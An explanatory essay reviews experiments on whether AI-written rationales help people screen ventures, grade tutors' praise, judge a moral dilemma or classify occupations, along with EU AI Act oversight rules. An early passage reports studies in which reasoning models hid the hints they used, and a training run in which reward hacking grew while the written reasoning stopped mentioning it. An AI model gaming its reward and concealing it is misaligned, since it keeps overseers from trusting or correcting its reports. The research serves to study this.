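# Do AI-generated rationales improve human decisions?

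## What an AI rationale is and how to tell whether it helped

AI systems advise people on whom to hire, what illness a patient has and whether a news story is true. The advice often includes a recommendation, such as pass or fail, and a rationale, which is text the system produces to justify that recommendation. Designers include rationales because they expect them to help people accept good advice and reject bad advice. Researchers test this by giving some people the recommendation with its rationale and others the recommendation alone, then comparing their decisions. Some papers call the recommendation-only condition the "black box".

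In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) showed people photographs of meals and asked about the share of fat in each. A simulated AI, with mistakes planned in advance, gave its own answer. One version of the display showed only that answer, while another also listed the main ingredients the AI had recognised. For one meal, the list named avocados and bacon, but the photograph showed apples and beets. Anyone who compares the list with the photograph has a strong reason to reject the answer, which they wouldn't have if they saw the answer alone. But someone who reads "avocados and bacon", assumes the meal is fatty and doesn't check the photograph may become more confident in a wrong answer than if they had seen no list.

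### Where the reasons come from

The older kind of explanation identifies parts of the input that affected the output. Software highlights the words that pushed a review toward "negative", lays a heatmap over the region of an X-ray that most affected a diagnosis, or lists an applicant's income and debts with an importance score for each. Methods such as LIME and SHAP estimate these scores by varying the inputs and recording how the output changes. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, note that different methods often conflict on the same model and case. Still, a calculation on the model connects the highlighted words to the output.

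Nothing forces a language model's rationale to match the computation behind its verdict. The model generates text a fragment at a time, each fragment a likely continuation of what precedes it. Given an application, the verdict "fail" and a request for reasons, it produces the sort of text that usually justifies a "fail". If clumsy English led the model to fail the applicant, it may still cite a weak business plan, because people often give that reason.

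The evidence so far is discouraging even for models that write out their reasoning before they answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reviews this evidence, including a 2025 finding by Chen and colleagues that when reasoning models relied on a hint to reach an answer, their written reasoning mentioned the hint less than 20% of the time.

Training can widen the gap between a model's written reasoning and what it does. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run, separate from any production model, that put pressure on the model's written reasoning. Google was studying reward hacking, which means earning a good score through a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. Hacking-related words became 61% rarer in the reasoning, while the features of hacked solutions became 26% more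 common. The share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run with the reasoning hidden, mentions stayed roughly constant, so the pressure on the text probably caused the drop.

These results concern reasoning that comes before an answer. It seems safe to infer that they extend to rationales written for a reader, because a rationale written after the answer is, if anything, more likely to differ from what caused the answer.

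Such a rationale can still be useful. If the text beside a "pass" cites a photograph of a working prototype on page three, the reader can check whether the photograph is there, regardless of what produced the model's output. Conversely, an exact account of the model's computation might give the reader nothing to check. Whether a rationale accurately describes the computation is therefore a separate question from whether it helps someone decide, and only experiments on people can answer the second.

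### The assumption and its place in law

The usual case for rationales depends on people reading them rather than skipping to the verdict. When a recommendation is wrong, its rationale must also contain a visible error, such as a fact that isn't in the file or a step that doesn't follow. The person must then notice the error, override the system, and have a better answer. They must also not start rejecting sound recommendations because the rationales read badly.

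Any of these steps can fail. Buçinca and colleagues point to evidence from cognitive science that people treat thinking as work and prefer shortcuts, even in medical diagnosis. The rationale for a wrong answer can also be flawed only in what it omits, with every sentence in it true. Spotting a flaw takes knowledge and time. Verification cost is the time and effort a person needs to check whether a recommendation is right. If checking takes as much time and effort as doing the task unaided, a busy person has little reason to check.

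European law relies on much the same chain. *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk systems, which include many used for hiring, education and access to essential services. Providers must supply these systems in a form that lets overseers "correctly interpret" the output, taking into account the interpretation tools available, and "disregard, override or reverse" it. The article does not require a written rationale. It does require that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output automatically or too much. Awareness alone may do little to prevent the bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A persuasive rationale would be a design feature of this kind.

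A separate provision, the European Commission's *Article 86*, gives people the right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from an organisation that has made a decision about them based on a high-risk system's output. The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person believes it adversely affects their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanations must cover the AI's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

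The two articles now have different start dates. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law of 2026, postponed the oversight rules. The law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in regulated products. The right to an explanation is in a chapter that was not postponed, and it has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the amended timetable in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. It is less clear how much anyone can use this right yet, because the rules that classify a system as high-risk were also postponed.

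A rejected applicant can use an explanation to appeal. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, defends the right to an explanation by arguing that people cannot challenge a decision without insight into why it went against them. Auditors can also search stored rationales for signs of unlawful or careless treatment. A rationale might work well for appeals or audits and still leave the original decision no better, or make it worse. The experiments on human decisions are about that original decision.

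### Counting right and wrong decisions

Take a task in which every case has a correct answer. Let p be the AI's accuracy, the share of cases in which its recommendation is right. Let a be the share of right recommendations that the person follows. Let r be error recovery, the share of wrong recommendations for which the person still reaches the right answer. A final decision can come out right because the AI was right and the person followed it, or because the AI was wrong and the person recovered. Adding the two gives

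accuracy = p·a + (1 − p)·r

Under-reliance means rejecting a correct recommendation, which happens in a share 1 − a of the cases where the AI is right. Overreliance means following a wrong recommendation. On a yes-or-no question, everyone who rejects a wrong recommendation gets the right answer, so the overreliance rate is 1 − r. With five options, a person can reject the AI's wrong answer and choose another wrong one, so the overreliance rate can be lower than 1 − r.

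Now add a rationale, and suppose it makes people more willing to follow the AI in general. Then a goes up by some amount Δa, and r goes down by some amount Δr. Putting the new values into the formula and subtracting the old accuracy leaves

change in accuracy = p·Δa − (1 − p)·Δr

The rationale therefore helps when p·Δa is greater than (1 − p)·Δr. Suppose a rises by 5 percentage points and r falls by 10, regardless of how often the AI is right. If the AI is right 80% of the time, decision accuracy gains 0.8 × 5 = 4 points and loses 0.2 × 10 = 2, a net gain of 2 points. If the AI is right half the time, decision accuracy gains 2.5 points and loses 5, a net loss of 2.5 points. The gain and loss are equal when the AI is right two-thirds of the time.

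This matters when reading experiments because researchers often set p themselves. Buçinca and colleagues, for example, included 6 errors in 24 questions. To get enough errors to study, an experimenter may include far more than a deployed system would make, so a rationale that hurt accuracy in the laboratory could raise it in the field. Substituting the field value of p isn't enough to predict the result there, because people who see fewer errors may grow less watchful, which could change a and r. The formula also counts all mistakes equally, so a hospital that considers a missed tumour worse than a false alarm would need to weight them differently.

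Accuracy alone can hide changes in how people use recommendations. Adherence is how often a person's final decision matches the recommendation, right or wrong. Discrimination is the ability to tell right recommendations from wrong ones. For yes-or-no questions, a simple measure of discrimination is the share of right recommendations that people follow minus the share of wrong ones that they follow, or a − (1 − r). In the worked example, people follow 5 points more of the right recommendations and 10 points more of the wrong ones, so discrimination drops by 5 points, even at p = 0.8, where accuracy improves. Mishra and colleagues note that the same gain in team accuracy can come from adopting correct advice more often or from better telling correct advice from incorrect advice. To distinguish the two, researchers have to report behaviour on right and wrong recommendations separately.

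If the AI is more accurate than the person, any push toward following it will tend to raise the person's accuracy, so a purely persuasive rationale is enough for some purposes. But a person who follows every recommendation has a = 1 and r = 0, and the formula then gives p, the AI's accuracy on its own. To beat the AI, the person must gain more by correcting its errors than they lose by rejecting its right recommendations, so (1 − p)·r must exceed p·(1 − a). At p = 0.8, rejecting 1% of the right recommendations cancels the gain from correcting 4% of the wrong ones. Human oversight has to meet this demanding standard if the overseer is there to improve on the AI's decisions.

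All of these quantities except adherence need an answer key. An objective criterion, such as whether a venture has built a prototype, supplies one because people can check it against facts. A subjective criterion, such as whether the venture's application is good enough to read further, rests on the evaluator's judgement. Researchers can still measure adherence on a subjective criterion, but for p, a and r they need a stand-in for the truth, typically the verdict of experts. An "error" then means a disagreement with those experts. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) observes that overreliance is harder to detect in areas without clear benchmarks, though it may be more consequential there. If a rationale makes evaluators agree with the AI more often on a subjective criterion, that by itself is evidence that the rationale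 influenced them, but not that they chose better or worse.

### Trust ratings, proxy tasks and the right comparison

Trust is an attitude, so asking people whether the rationale helped, though much easier, may not show whether they acted on it. Ibrahim and colleagues stress that trust and reliance can differ, because people also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload, whatever they think of it.

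The food experiments show that ratings can mislead, because participants put more trust in the explanation that left them worse at catching the AI's errors. Alongside the ingredient list, Buçinca and colleagues tested a second explanation, four photographs of plates that the AI treated as similar to the one in question. In the main experiment, participants made their own decisions about fat content. They rated the AI with the ingredient lists as more trustworthy (3.68 against 3.44 on a five-point scale), and 65% chose that version when asked which they trusted more. But when the AI was wrong, participants answered correctly only 48% of the time with the lists, compared with 63% with the photographs.

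Total accuracy would barely have shown this 15-point difference in error recovery. When the AI was right, participants scored 78% with photographs and 81% with lists. If the AI is right three times in four, the formula gives total accuracy of about 74% with photographs and 73% with lists.

Another shortcut is the proxy task, in which people study the explanation and predict the AI's answer instead of making the decision themselves. The assumption is that someone who can predict a system understands it. Buçinca and colleagues also ran this kind of task, with 183 participants and the same two kinds of explanation. Participants predicted the AI equally well with both, at 64%, including on the cases where it erred, but this time they tended to trust the photographs more. A designer relying on the proxy task would have seen no difference in performance and would have drawn the wrong conclusion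 about which explanation users preferred.

The likely reason is that a proxy task makes people study the explanation, whereas people making a real decision can glance at it or ignore it. A small follow-up fits this account. When 11 people made the real decisions while thinking aloud, 8 preferred the photographs, as in the proxy task, and the researchers suspected that talking had made them think harder than they otherwise would. Ratings can also be manipulated. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which participants trusted a biased model almost ten times more with misleading explanations than with truthful ones that revealed the bias.

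To tell whether a rationale helped, we have to measure decisions, and the result depends on which groups we compare. In the main food experiment, people without any AI answered 46% of questions correctly, people who saw only the AI's recommendations answered 68% correctly, and people who saw recommendations with explanations answered 74% correctly. Of the 28-point improvement, 22 points came with the recommendation and 6 with the explanation. The 6-point difference was statistically significant, and the researchers obtained the same main results when they repeated the experiment, but only 19 people saw the recommendation alone, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

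A comparison with no AI is the right one for a manager deciding whether to buy the system. It provides very little evidence about whether the system should give reasons, because it measures the combined effect of the recommendation and the rationale. The distinction matters because a meta-analysis that Mishra and colleagues cite found that AI assistance improved performance but that explanations added nothing on average.

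## Screening social ventures at MIT Solve: factual and subjective criteria

MIT Solve, a programme at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, runs yearly competitions for ventures that apply technology to social problems. More than 2,200 ventures applied in 2024. Staff reject about half of the applications before outside judges read the rest, and they no longer have enough time for this work. *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which researchers at Harvard and the University of Washington and two MIT Solve employees tested whether AI advice could help with this first cut. Some participants had no AI advice, some saw only the AI's recommendation, and some saw the recommendation with a rationale.

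In the best-known result, a rationale made people more likely to reject an application when the AI recommended rejecting it on subjective grounds, but made no detectable difference when the grounds were factual.

### The task and the advice

The researchers randomly picked 48 of the 531 applications to the 2024 Global Health Equity Challenge, and 228 people screened them. The researchers counted 72 as experts because they had ties to MIT Solve, 20 as staff and 52 as reviewers or affiliates. The other 156 were 113 business undergraduates at the University of Washington and 43 people from a leadership programme for low-income, first-generation college students and recent graduates. Each person worked under two of the three conditions, in random order, and screened 5 to 15 applications in each. They made 3,002 decisions, more than 20 per application in each condition.

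An application had to meet five criteria, and failing any one of them meant rejection:

1. The application is complete, appropriate and intelligible.
2. The venture has reached at least the prototype stage.
3. It addresses the question set by the competition.
4. It is powered by technology.
5. Its quality is good enough that an outside reviewer should take the time to read and score it.

In interviews, MIT Solve staff and regular screeners told the researchers they considered criteria 1 and 5 subjective, based on opinion or gut instinct, and criteria 2, 3 and 4 objective. The researchers adopted that division.

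The advice came from OpenAI's GPT-4. It assessed each application five times, once per criterion, with two past applications as examples, one that had met the criterion and one that hadn't. The researchers asked it to reason step by step and then give a probability that the application met the criterion. They counted 75% or more as a pass, a cutoff they call somewhat arbitrary and set to suit the organisers' aim of screening out more than half of the applications. They also told the model to pass only applications that clearly met the criterion, and criterion 5 called for "very high quality". The model recommended passing 20 applications and rejecting 28.

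People in the recommendation-alone condition saw the model's pass or fail verdict on each criterion. People in the rationale condition also saw a justification of around 200 words for each verdict. The model generated its reasoning before its probability, so the text may have influenced the verdict, but Lane and colleagues warn that the text is not a record of how the model decided.

Everyone could read the full application and an AI-written summary of it, so even the group without AI advice had some help from AI. A timer counted down 2.5 minutes for each application. Five 200-word rationales would take a typical adult about four minutes to read. Yet people with rationales took no longer to decide, on average, than people without them, so any time they spent reading rationales must have come largely out of the time they spent on the application.

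### Which decisions the rationales changed

People with no AI advice passed 68% of the applications they saw, compared with 62% for those given only the AI's recommendation and 57% for those also given a rationale. The AI itself passed 42%. Decisions matched the AI's recommendation 54% of the time without advice, 73% with the recommendation alone and 75% with a rationale, so the recommendation accounted for nearly all of the increase in overall agreement.

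The picture changes when the decisions are split by what the AI recommended. This table gives the share of decisions that passed the application:

| AI's recommendation | Applications | No AI advice | Recommendation alone | With rationale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 20 | 78.0% | 88.4% | 88.4% |
| Fail on objective criteria | 11 | 40.7% | 17.8% | 21.1% |
| Fail on subjective criteria | 17 | 76.3% | 56.0% | 44.5% |

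When the AI recommended passing an application, people's pass rate rose by 10.4 percentage points, with or without a rationale. When the AI recommended failing an application on objective criteria, their failure rate rose by 22.9 points with the recommendation alone and by 19.6 points with a rationale, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.689). On subjective criteria, the failure rate rose by 20.3 points with the recommendation alone and by 31.8 points with a rationale. This 11.5-point difference was statistically significant (p = 0.006).

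People also adopted the AI's kind of reason for failing an application. Anyone who failed an application had to name the criterion it didn't meet. Among applications that the AI failed on subjective criteria, people gave a failing decision for a subjective reason about 11% of the time without advice, 34% with the AI's recommendation alone, and 43% with a rationale as well. They failed these applications for an objective reason 11% to 13% of the time in all three conditions.

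Screeners without AI advice passed almost the same share of the applications that the AI passed (78.0%) as of those that it failed on subjective criteria (76.3%). They agreed with only 24% of the AI's subjective failures, compared with 59% of its objective failures. Interviews with screeners suggested that this is partly because people tend to give a venture the benefit of the doubt when they see no clear factual reason to reject it. The strict instructions on quality probably widened the disagreement.

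### Expertise, trust and mouse clicks

Lane and colleagues found no significant difference between experts and others in how they responded when the AI recommended failing an application, on either factual or subjective criteria. But the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate difference, and the "experts" were people with a tie to MIT Solve, who did not necessarily know much about health care. Experts did respond differently to recommendations to pass. When these came with a rationale, non-experts became about 16 percentage points more likely to pass the application, compared with about 3 points for experts.

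People who reported more trust in AI in a survey after screening were more likely to follow its recommendations to pass an application. But trust did not significantly predict how they responded to its recommendations to fail an application on subjective criteria, where rationales had their largest effect.

The researchers also counted mouse clicks in every session except the one with MIT Solve staff, as a rough measure of how deeply people engaged with an application. They report that when the AI failed an application on objective criteria and gave a rationale, people who clicked more were more likely to override it. Their regression supports a weaker claim. Among people without AI advice, those who clicked more were more likely to fail an application. This relationship was about a quarter as strong among people with rationales, but it ran in the same direction, so heavy clickers in that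 group were no more likely than light clickers to overrule the AI.

On subjective failures, more clicking was associated with more agreement with the AI, especially among people who saw the recommendation without a rationale. Lane and colleagues suggest that these people had to search the application for the AI's reason, which the others could read in the rationale. That is plausible, but the researchers did not assign people to click more or less. People may click more on applications that already look weak, and failing an application required the extra step of selecting a criterion. The click data are therefore weak evidence about whether rationales made people more or less careful.

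### Does the kind of criterion explain the difference?

In the 2024 paper, Lane and colleagues did not test whether rationales had different effects on subjective and factual questions. They analysed the two groups of applications separately, and a significant effect in one group but not the other is not enough to show that the effects differ. The paper therefore does not establish that rationales persuade people on subjective questions but not on factual ones, although it is often summarised that way.

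The rationale raised failures by 11.5 points on subjective criteria and lowered them by 3.3 points on objective criteria, a gap of 14.8 points. A rough calculation from the published standard errors gives a margin of error of about 11 points either way, so the gap would probably be statistically significant if all the decisions were independent. They weren't, because each person made many of them. When the researchers adjusted for how lenient each screener was, their estimates implied smaller gaps of about 6 points for experts and 10 points for non-experts, with wider margins of error.

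The contrast also rests on a small number of applications, 11 that the AI failed on objective criteria and 17 that it failed on subjective ones. Having more people screen the same 28 applications would not tell us much about how rationales work on others. If three or four of the 17 happened to have especially convincing rationales, they could account for much of the effect.

Lane and colleagues also do not explain how they grouped applications that failed on both objective and subjective criteria. There may have been many, since a venture without a prototype could easily fall short of "very high quality" as well. If such applications went into the objective group, people screening them also read rationales about quality. When people with AI advice failed an application in the objective group, about half of them gave a subjective reason.

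The labels also don't match what people can and can't check. Criterion 1 counts as subjective, but its instructions included failing any application that was not in English or that answered required questions in a few words, which anyone can check. Criterion 4 counts as objective, but the model had to assess whether the venture would still work without its technology. Reasonable people could disagree about that for a network of village clinics that takes bookings through an app.

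The most serious problem is that the two groups also differed in how often people disagreed with the AI to begin with. A rationale can only change decisions that would otherwise go against the AI. With the recommendation alone, 56% of decisions on subjective failures went against the AI, compared with only 17.8% on objective failures. Adding a rationale shifted 11.5 of the 56 points on subjective failures, or about one in five. The same proportion on objective failures would have raised failures by just under 4 points. The estimate was a 3.3-point fall, with a margin of about 8 points either way, so the data don't rule out a 4-point rise. Rationales may therefore be just as persuasive on objective criteria as on subjective ones.

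To settle this, an experiment would need to compare factual and subjective criteria at the same level of initial disagreement with the AI. That would require some factual questions on which people usually disagree with the AI and some subjective ones on which they usually agree.

Another possible explanation is that people who saw the recommendation alone still saw which criterion an application had failed. "Fail" beside the prototype criterion is already close to a reason. The application form asked ventures to explain what made them a prototype rather than a concept, so a screener could go straight to that answer. "Fail" beside the quality criterion doesn't direct the screener to any particular part of the application. A rationale would therefore add more information about quality, even for someone who is no easier to persuade about quality than about facts.

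The finding that rationales increased rejections among the 17 applications is fairly secure, because it barely changed when the researchers adjusted for differences between applications and between screeners. A reasonable hypothesis is that this happened because the criteria were subjective, but the experiment was not designed to test it.

### Did the decisions get better?

Readers can easily mistake more agreement with the AI for better decisions. *The Future of Decision-Making*, the Harvard Business School AI Institute's summary of the 2024 paper, calls the version with rationales "particularly effective", especially for subjective criteria. The evidence it gives is that people followed that version more often.

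The 2024 paper also has a measure of quality that doesn't depend on agreement with the AI. MIT Solve judges rated the applications on four qualities: how well they matched the competition's aims, how innovative they were, how feasible, and how much impact they might have. Each judge rated six applications, and the researchers averaged the scores. If people screen well, the applications they pass should have higher ratings than those they fail. The table shows the size of that gap, in rating points:

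| Quality rated by judges | No AI advice | Recommendation alone | With rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match with the competition's aims | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Innovativeness | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Feasibility | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Impact | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.29 |

Both kinds of AI advice produced a larger gap than no advice on all four qualities, although the advantage of rationales on impact was only marginally significant. Lane and colleagues conclude that people who saw the recommendation alone outperformed both other groups, but they did not test the two kinds of advice against each other. The recommendation alone did better on three qualities and the rationale on one. These differences were at most 0.07 points, about as much as chance would be expected to produce.

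In a later version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) reach a conclusion closer to these figures. They report that both kinds of AI advice beat unaided screening, but that rationales did not improve quality over the recommendation alone. They also warn that rationales may lead people to reject more unconventional ventures with high potential.

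They also report that people followed the AI more when its rationales were persuasive and when they were consistent across criteria. Consistency is a poor reason for confidence here, because the same model produced all of a venture's rationales from the same application. A mistake about what the venture does could appear in every one.

A third version appeared in 2026 and is less favourable to rationales. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes the researchers' finding that recommendations alone "improve decision quality, whereas narrative explanations do not". According to *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, an article by the technology consultancy Okoone, the researchers now judged quality by the verdict of four human experts. Rationales reduced false positives (applications that people passed and the experts would have rejected) but substantially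 increased false negatives (applications that people rejected and the experts would have passed).

Some coverage goes further. APH Networks' *When AI explains its decision, humans may stop thinking independently*, which reposts the opening of a Computerworld report, says that rationales degrade human judgement. The sentence Wright quotes says only that rationales failed to improve decisions. Only one kind of advice was shown to beat unaided screening, but that doesn't prove that the two kinds differ from each other.

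The press accounts by Wright and Okoone both describe all 228 screeners as experienced, although about half were undergraduates. Okoone says people accepted the AI's recommendations 67% of the time, but in the 2024 paper that average includes decisions by people who saw no recommendation. Neither account gives false positive or false negative rates, so it is hard to tell how large the harm was.

The three versions rank the conditions differently, but they all analyse the same experiment, so they aren't three independent tests. None of them found that adding a rationale led to better choices than the recommendation alone.

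### Wrongful rejections and lost overrides

The researchers call correctly rejecting a wrong recommendation a "productive override", and error recovery measures these overrides. In the 2026 version, as Wright quotes it, they argue that rationales suppress productive overrides by "substituting persuasive text for independent verification". The timing data fit this account, since people with rationales had more to read but took no longer to decide.

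A simpler possibility is that a rationale makes people override the AI less often, whether it is right or wrong. They would then make fewer productive overrides and also fewer mistaken ones. Where the AI recommends rejection, this would mean fewer false positives and more false negatives, which is the pattern Okoone describes. Fewer productive overrides alone therefore don't show that people got worse at telling the AI's correct recommendations from its incorrect ones.

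If the rationale does have this general effect, its value depends on how often the AI is right. Take the applications that the AI failed on subjective criteria, and let p be the share of those failures that were correct. Suppose that the extra 11.5 points of rejections fell equally on applications that deserved to fail and on those that didn't. The formula for the change in accuracy then becomes

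change in accuracy = 11.5·p − 11.5·(1 − p) = 11.5·(2p − 1)

The rationale helps if the AI is right more than half the time when it fails a venture on subjective criteria, and hurts if it is right less often. Accuracy rises by almost 6 points if these decisions are right 75% of the time and falls by the same amount if they are right 25% of the time.

The value of p depends on whose judgement counts as correct. The organisers wanted to reject more than half of the applications. By that standard, the unaided screeners, who passed 68%, were too lenient, and rationales moved people in the right direction. If the unaided screeners' verdicts are the standard, p is only about 0.24 and rationales made decisions worse. The four experts' judgements are a third standard. The best test would be what the ventures went on to achieve, but the 2024 paper relies on ratings.

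For the objective criteria, the researchers could have checked whether each venture had a prototype, counted how often the AI got this wrong, and tested whether people with rationales caught more of the errors. The 2024 paper reports no such check, so it doesn't show whether rationales help people catch factual errors, which is where one would most expect them to help.

The two kinds of mistake also have different consequences. If a screener wrongly passes an application, a judge spends some time on it but can still turn it down, whereas a wrongly rejected venture is out of the competition. MIT Solve normally guards against wrongful rejections by having two people screen each application independently and discuss any disagreement.

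Shared AI advice could weaken that safeguard. For applications that the AI failed on subjective criteria, screeners recommended rejection in 24% of decisions without advice, 44% with the recommendation alone and 55.5% with a rationale. If two screeners decided independently at those rates, both would reject the application, and so not discuss it, about 6% of the time without advice, 19% with the recommendation alone and 31% with a rationale. The experiment did not include paired screening, and this calculation treats all 17 applications as alike. Still, it suggests that a moderate effect on individual screeners could become a large one in the normal procedure.

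Several of the screeners interviewed wanted to form their own opinion before seeing the AI's, which would preserve some independence but take more time and effort. Okoone reports that in 2026 the researchers also proposed showing reasons both for and against an application, and disclosing when the model is uncertain. MIT Solve has used a version of this disclosure. *Did AI Get It Right?* describes a screening tool that MIT Solve developed with Harvard and the University of Washington. The tool gave each application a "passing probability" and sorted it into "Pass", "Fail" or "To Review".

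## Labelling, grading and hiring: other judgements without an agreed answer

At MIT Solve, rationales led people to reject more applications on subjective grounds. If that happened because the grounds were subjective, rationales should also sway people who grade, label or hire, and sway them more than people answering questions of fact. Few experiments can test this, because most don't compare the same recommendation with and without a rationale. Of two that do, one found that rationales made people follow an AI more when they graded tutors, while the other found no such increase when people judged a moral dilemma.

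### Grading tutors' praise

Tutoring researchers define effective praise as praise that credits a student's effort on something specific, unlike "good job", which could apply to anything. In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 47 trained tutors and 48 laypeople to judge whether tutors' messages met this standard. Each person judged 20 messages without AI and 20 in each of four conditions with advice from GPT-4: its recommendation alone, with a written rationale, with the relevant words of the message highlighted, and with both. GPT-4 was right about 16 of every 20 messages.

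Because one condition showed the recommendation alone, the experiment isolates the effect of the rationale. Each cell gives the figure for tutors, then for laypeople:

| What people saw | Wrong recommendations followed | Right recommendations rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation alone | 66.0% / 75.5% | 20.6% / 13.4% | 70.3% / 74.2% |
| With written rationale | 75.0% / 79.7% | 15.6% / 11.5% | 72.6% / 74.8% |
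| With highlighting | 65.4% / 79.2% | 20.2% / 9.9% | 70.7% / 76.2% |
| With both | 71.8% / 83.9% | 16.0% / 8.3% | 72.9% / 76.8% |

Written rationales significantly increased overreliance and significantly reduced under-reliance. Highlighting had no significant effect on either, and neither kind of explanation significantly changed accuracy.

Tutors who read a rationale followed right recommendations 5 percentage points more often and wrong ones 9 points more often. With the AI right 80% of the time, that works out to a gain of about 2 points in accuracy (0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 9). The gap between how often they followed right and wrong recommendations fell from 13 points to 9, and the gap for laypeople fell from 11 to 9. The rationales therefore seem to have persuaded people without helping them tell good advice from bad.

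Across both groups, the rationale cut the share of decisions that went against the AI from about 19% to 15%, removing roughly one disagreement in five, the same proportion as on MIT Solve's subjective criteria. People at MIT Solve took no longer when they had rationales to read. Here, however, the time per message rose from about 6 seconds to 10 for tutors and from 7 to 12 for laypeople, so spending too little time reading can't be the only reason that rationales persuade people.

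Expertise generally made people more resistant to the AI. Without the AI, tutors and laypeople were about equally accurate, at 70% and 71%. With it, laypeople were somewhat more accurate than tutors because they followed its recommendations more, and these were usually right. The rationale affected tutors more than laypeople, but Chen and colleagues report no test of that difference, and each person saw only four wrong recommendations per condition.

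The labels used to judge answers right or wrong are also open to some doubt. Two senior tutors labelled the messages, and a learning scientist settled their disagreements. The senior tutors agreed fairly well, with a kappa of 0.76 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Yet the trained tutors in the experiment matched these labels only 70% of the time, and calling every message effective would have scored 65%. On the messages that the AI got "wrong", people without AI gave the same answer as the AI slightly more than half the time, so some of these errors may have been reasonable readings of the message.

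### Moral advice with and without an argument

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, studied a question with no agreed answer. They asked 1,269 people whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge, killing him, to stop a runaway trolley that would otherwise kill five others. Each person first read advice from ChatGPT for or against pushing, which the researchers attributed to either ChatGPT or a "moral advisor". The advice came with or without the sentences that argued for it, so this design also isolates the effect of the rationale.

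The advice had a large effect. Among people who knew it came from ChatGPT and saw no argument, 77% thought pushing was right when the advice favoured it, compared with 23% when the advice opposed it. With an argument, the figures were 70% and 27%. The results for the "moral advisor" were similar, and none of the differences between advice with and without an argument was statistically significant. Averaged over the four comparisons, adherence was about 3 points lower with an argument, with a margin of error of roughly 5 points. An increase as large as MIT Solve's 11.5 points is therefore very unlikely here.

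People nonetheless rated ChatGPT's advice as more plausible when it came with an argument (3.95, against 3.29 without one, on a scale from 0 to 6). Krügel and colleagues conclude that people take any advice as an easy way out of a dilemma and justify it to themselves afterwards.

Another explanation is that a rationale persuades only when it adds something to the recommendation. This could also account for the MIT Solve result. Anyone who reads "push him" next to a story about five people on a track can guess the reason. One dilemma with two short arguments can't establish this explanation, but it does show that rationales don't always influence people more on subjective questions.

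### Which recommendations people override

A recruiter searching for candidates online may have to infer people's occupations from short biographies. In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022) asked 600 people whether each of 14 such biographies belonged to a professor or a teacher. The researchers knew the true occupations, but they left out easy cases and participants could not look up the answers.

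All participants saw the same recommendations, eight right and six wrong. The six wrong ones all followed a gender stereotype, labelling three female professors as teachers and three male teachers as professors. One group saw only the recommendations. A second also saw words related to the job highlighted, such as "research", and a third saw words related to gender highlighted, such as pronouns or "husband". The experiment therefore isolates the effect of the explanation, though highlighted words are not a written rationale.

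Accuracy was 59% without highlighting, 57% with job-related words highlighted and 58% with gendered words highlighted, differences small enough to be chance. But McCombs School of Business' *When Should Humans Override AI?* reports that people overrode recommendations 4.5 percentage points more often when they saw gendered words highlighted than when they saw job-related ones, and that the overrides were no more accurate.

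The highlighting also changed who suffered from the mistakes. Without it, people mistook 41% of women professors for teachers, but 22% of men professors. Highlighting gendered words cut this gap from 19 points to 10, while highlighting job-related words widened it. The same happened when people mistook teachers for professors, an error that favoured men. Participants who saw gendered words highlighted appear to have suspected bias and overruled stereotypical recommendations more often, whether these were right or wrong.

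That made the decisions fairer by the usual standard of equal error rates. But the two versions of the AI gave identical recommendations, so the gendered words did not indicate which recommendations were wrong. The gap narrowed because the researchers had chosen errors that all followed the stereotype. If an AI used the same words but made no such errors, the same overrides could create a gap.

Participants rated the AI as fairer when it highlighted job-related words (3.53 versus 2.54 out of 5), even though that version led to less equal outcomes. A company could exploit this by choosing explanations that look neutral. People may also avoid explanations that would reveal bias. Harvard Business School reports that participants in Alex Chan's loan experiment readily used AI predictions but were much less eager to see what those predictions might reveal about fairness.

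### Suggestions without reasons

Recommendations without reasons can greatly change subjective judgements. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 online workers label excerpts from community conversations. The main set had 200 excerpts in which New Yorkers discussed health and vaccination, and 20 possible labels, such as "Mistrust or Skepticism". Five people read each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it. Some workers had no help, while others saw labels suggested by GPT-4 without reasons, so the experiment can't show what a rationale adds.

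Without help, a majority of the five workers chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had picked. When they could see its suggestions, a majority chose 81% to 87%, depending on how the suggestions appeared. All five agreed on 8% of GPT-4's labels without help and up to 38% with it. The suggestions made workers more confident but didn't save time.

The suggestions also changed what a researcher would conclude from the conversations. Unaided workers applied the label "Basing decisions on data" to 4 excerpts, which made it the rarest of the personal motives for vaccination. With suggestions, workers applied it to 19, and it tied for second place. The increase isn't necessarily a mistake, because unaided workers had 20 labels to keep in mind and may have overlooked some that applied. The suggestions may have reminded them.

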